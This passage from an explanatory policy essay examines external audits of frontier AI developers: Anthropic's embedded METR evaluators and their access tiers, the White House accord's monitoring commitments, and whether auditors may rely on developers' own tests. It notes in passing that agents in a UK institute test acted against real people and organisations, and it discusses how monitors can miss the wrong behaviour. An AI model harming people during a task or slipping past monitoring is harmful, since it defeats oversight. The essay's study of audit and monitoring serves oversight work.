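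Compliance is still some evidence of safety. In the earlier worked example, the developer's test passed a dangerous model with probability 0.30, and a pass raised the probability of the safety claim to 0.88. If an auditor's checks rule out some careless mistakes and so reduce 0.30 to 0.25, the probability becomes 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.075) = 0.90. An independent test that the model also passed raised it to 0.96. (These numbers are illustrative.)

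A compliance review can also find problems that no test of a model would reveal, such as executives overruling the safety team or poor protection of an unreleased model against theft. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation because risk also comes from a company's governance and computing hardware. They also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only validating the company's approach. An Illinois auditor has limited room to do so because the audit mainly covers compliance with the law and the developer's framework.

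### What became of the embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. The negotiations were difficult. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from 15 October, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open.

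Under the terms Anthropic announced that day, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data or legally privileged information. They normally can't see model architecture either, but Clubic reports that Anthropic may share it after internal approval if the stakes justify it. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. In March, by contrast, Anthropic could have blocked METR's whole review of the Opus 4.6 report.

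Limits on access are easy to confuse with limits on publication, and news reports differ on which ones Anthropic applies to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, says Anthropic can remove customer data, privileged information and architecture from METR's reports. CNA and Clubic say METR doesn't normally see this material. The difference matters because METR can tell readers about a passage that Anthropic removed, but it can't judge the importance of records it has never seen.

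Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions the evaluator can dispute publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

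SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. This is a reasonable way to build trust, but it gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic when readers most want it to be critical. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on arrangements for model evaluations and adversarial testing, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

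According to Clubic, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a regulator sends the bank examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to let METR stay. Experts quoted by CNA were also concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

Clubic also reports that METR's embedded team works separately from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets and keeps the team's judgments apart from METR's other dealings with the company, but those colleagues, who know Anthropic's systems well, can't check the team's work.

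METR had asked developers the day before the announcement to let evaluators interview staff privately and publish on time, and to disclose any redactions and limits on access. The redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic's research showed why the last request matters. OpenAI signed its own agreements with METR and three other evaluators that month, though Mowshowitz judged the access narrower than promised.

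### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord fits on one page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

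The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee it all. The outsider's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

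This wording allows different kinds of work. An evaluator could attack a company's monitoring system and see what gets through, as METR has done at Anthropic and OpenAI, or could interview the staff who run it and read their reports. Either approach could lead the evaluator to conclude that the controls operate as intended, but only the attack would be an own-method test. Neither would show that the controls were intended to do enough, because a monitor can work exactly as intended and still watch for the wrong behaviour.

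The accord doesn't define independence, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or specify how to test. The companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards themselves. The outside evaluator reports to the board committee, which should help if managers tend to ignore bad news, but the companies didn't promise to publish anything.

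By early December, the administration's AI task force had met the companies and set a deadline for the external auditor, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline puts some pressure on companies that had made only a general promise, but it doesn't by itself settle what the auditor must examine. The task force must also report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027. The signatories accepted that turning their promises into law may later make sense.

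### Should the law let outsiders rely on developers' tests?

Cost is one reason to allow it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected to an earlier version of California's AB 1405, saying that audits are expensive and the audit industry is young, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Homewood and colleagues also list cost as a drawback of compliance reviews, though these are usually cheaper than tests. The cost argument is weak for the largest companies, because Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for a basic audit that includes outside testing is $600,000, or 0.12% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. It is stronger for small developers, which Illinois exempts.

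The shortage of qualified evaluators is more serious. If every large developer had to commission independent tests in 2028, some would have to hire people with little experience of eliciting a model's best performance. Those people would get low scores, which would look reassuring. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise if it expands faster than its quality improves. A legal duty would attract money and people to the field, but training evaluators takes time. One answer is the European code's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator. A law could tighten it by requiring the developer to publish how it searched and what terms it offered.

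Developers can also argue that outside tests endanger security. Evaluators may need a version of the model without safeguards, and in July 2026 agents in one of the UK institute's tests acted against real people and organisations. Reading test records on the developer's premises is safer. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms, and that a few members of an audit team could see the most sensitive material on site. These arrangements address concerns about leaks better than concerns about containment. For dangerous tests, the outsider could design the tasks and control the scoring while the model stays on the developer's isolated systems.

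One reason to require independent tests is that the developer has an interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of companies in other industries that check their own work. Defenders of relying on the developer's tests can correctly answer that a competent auditor who reads the transcripts and recounts the scores will catch many errors in the records, including dishonest ones. But the records may not reveal weak elicitation, and a reviewer can't measure its effect.

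Opponents of a testing duty can also object that nobody agrees on the right tests, so a law might force evaluators to use a method that is soon out of date. This is a good argument against writing benchmarks into a statute, but a law could still impose a duty to commission a test and let the evaluator choose the method, which is roughly what the European code does. Evaluators would sometimes disagree with the developer and with each other, so the law would need to require that all the conflicting results be published.

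On balance, outside evaluators should be allowed to rely on most of a developer's results once they have checked the records, but not on the few low scores that keep a model below a danger threshold. For those scores, the law should require at least one test that the developer neither designed nor scored. Yearly audits are too infrequent, because a developer may release several models between them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that a major release trigger a new review.

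SB 315 doesn't prevent a developer from commissioning an outside test alongside the compulsory audit, and it requires the auditor to describe the audit's methods. An auditor who didn't run any models should say so on the first page of the report, next to the finding that the developer complied.
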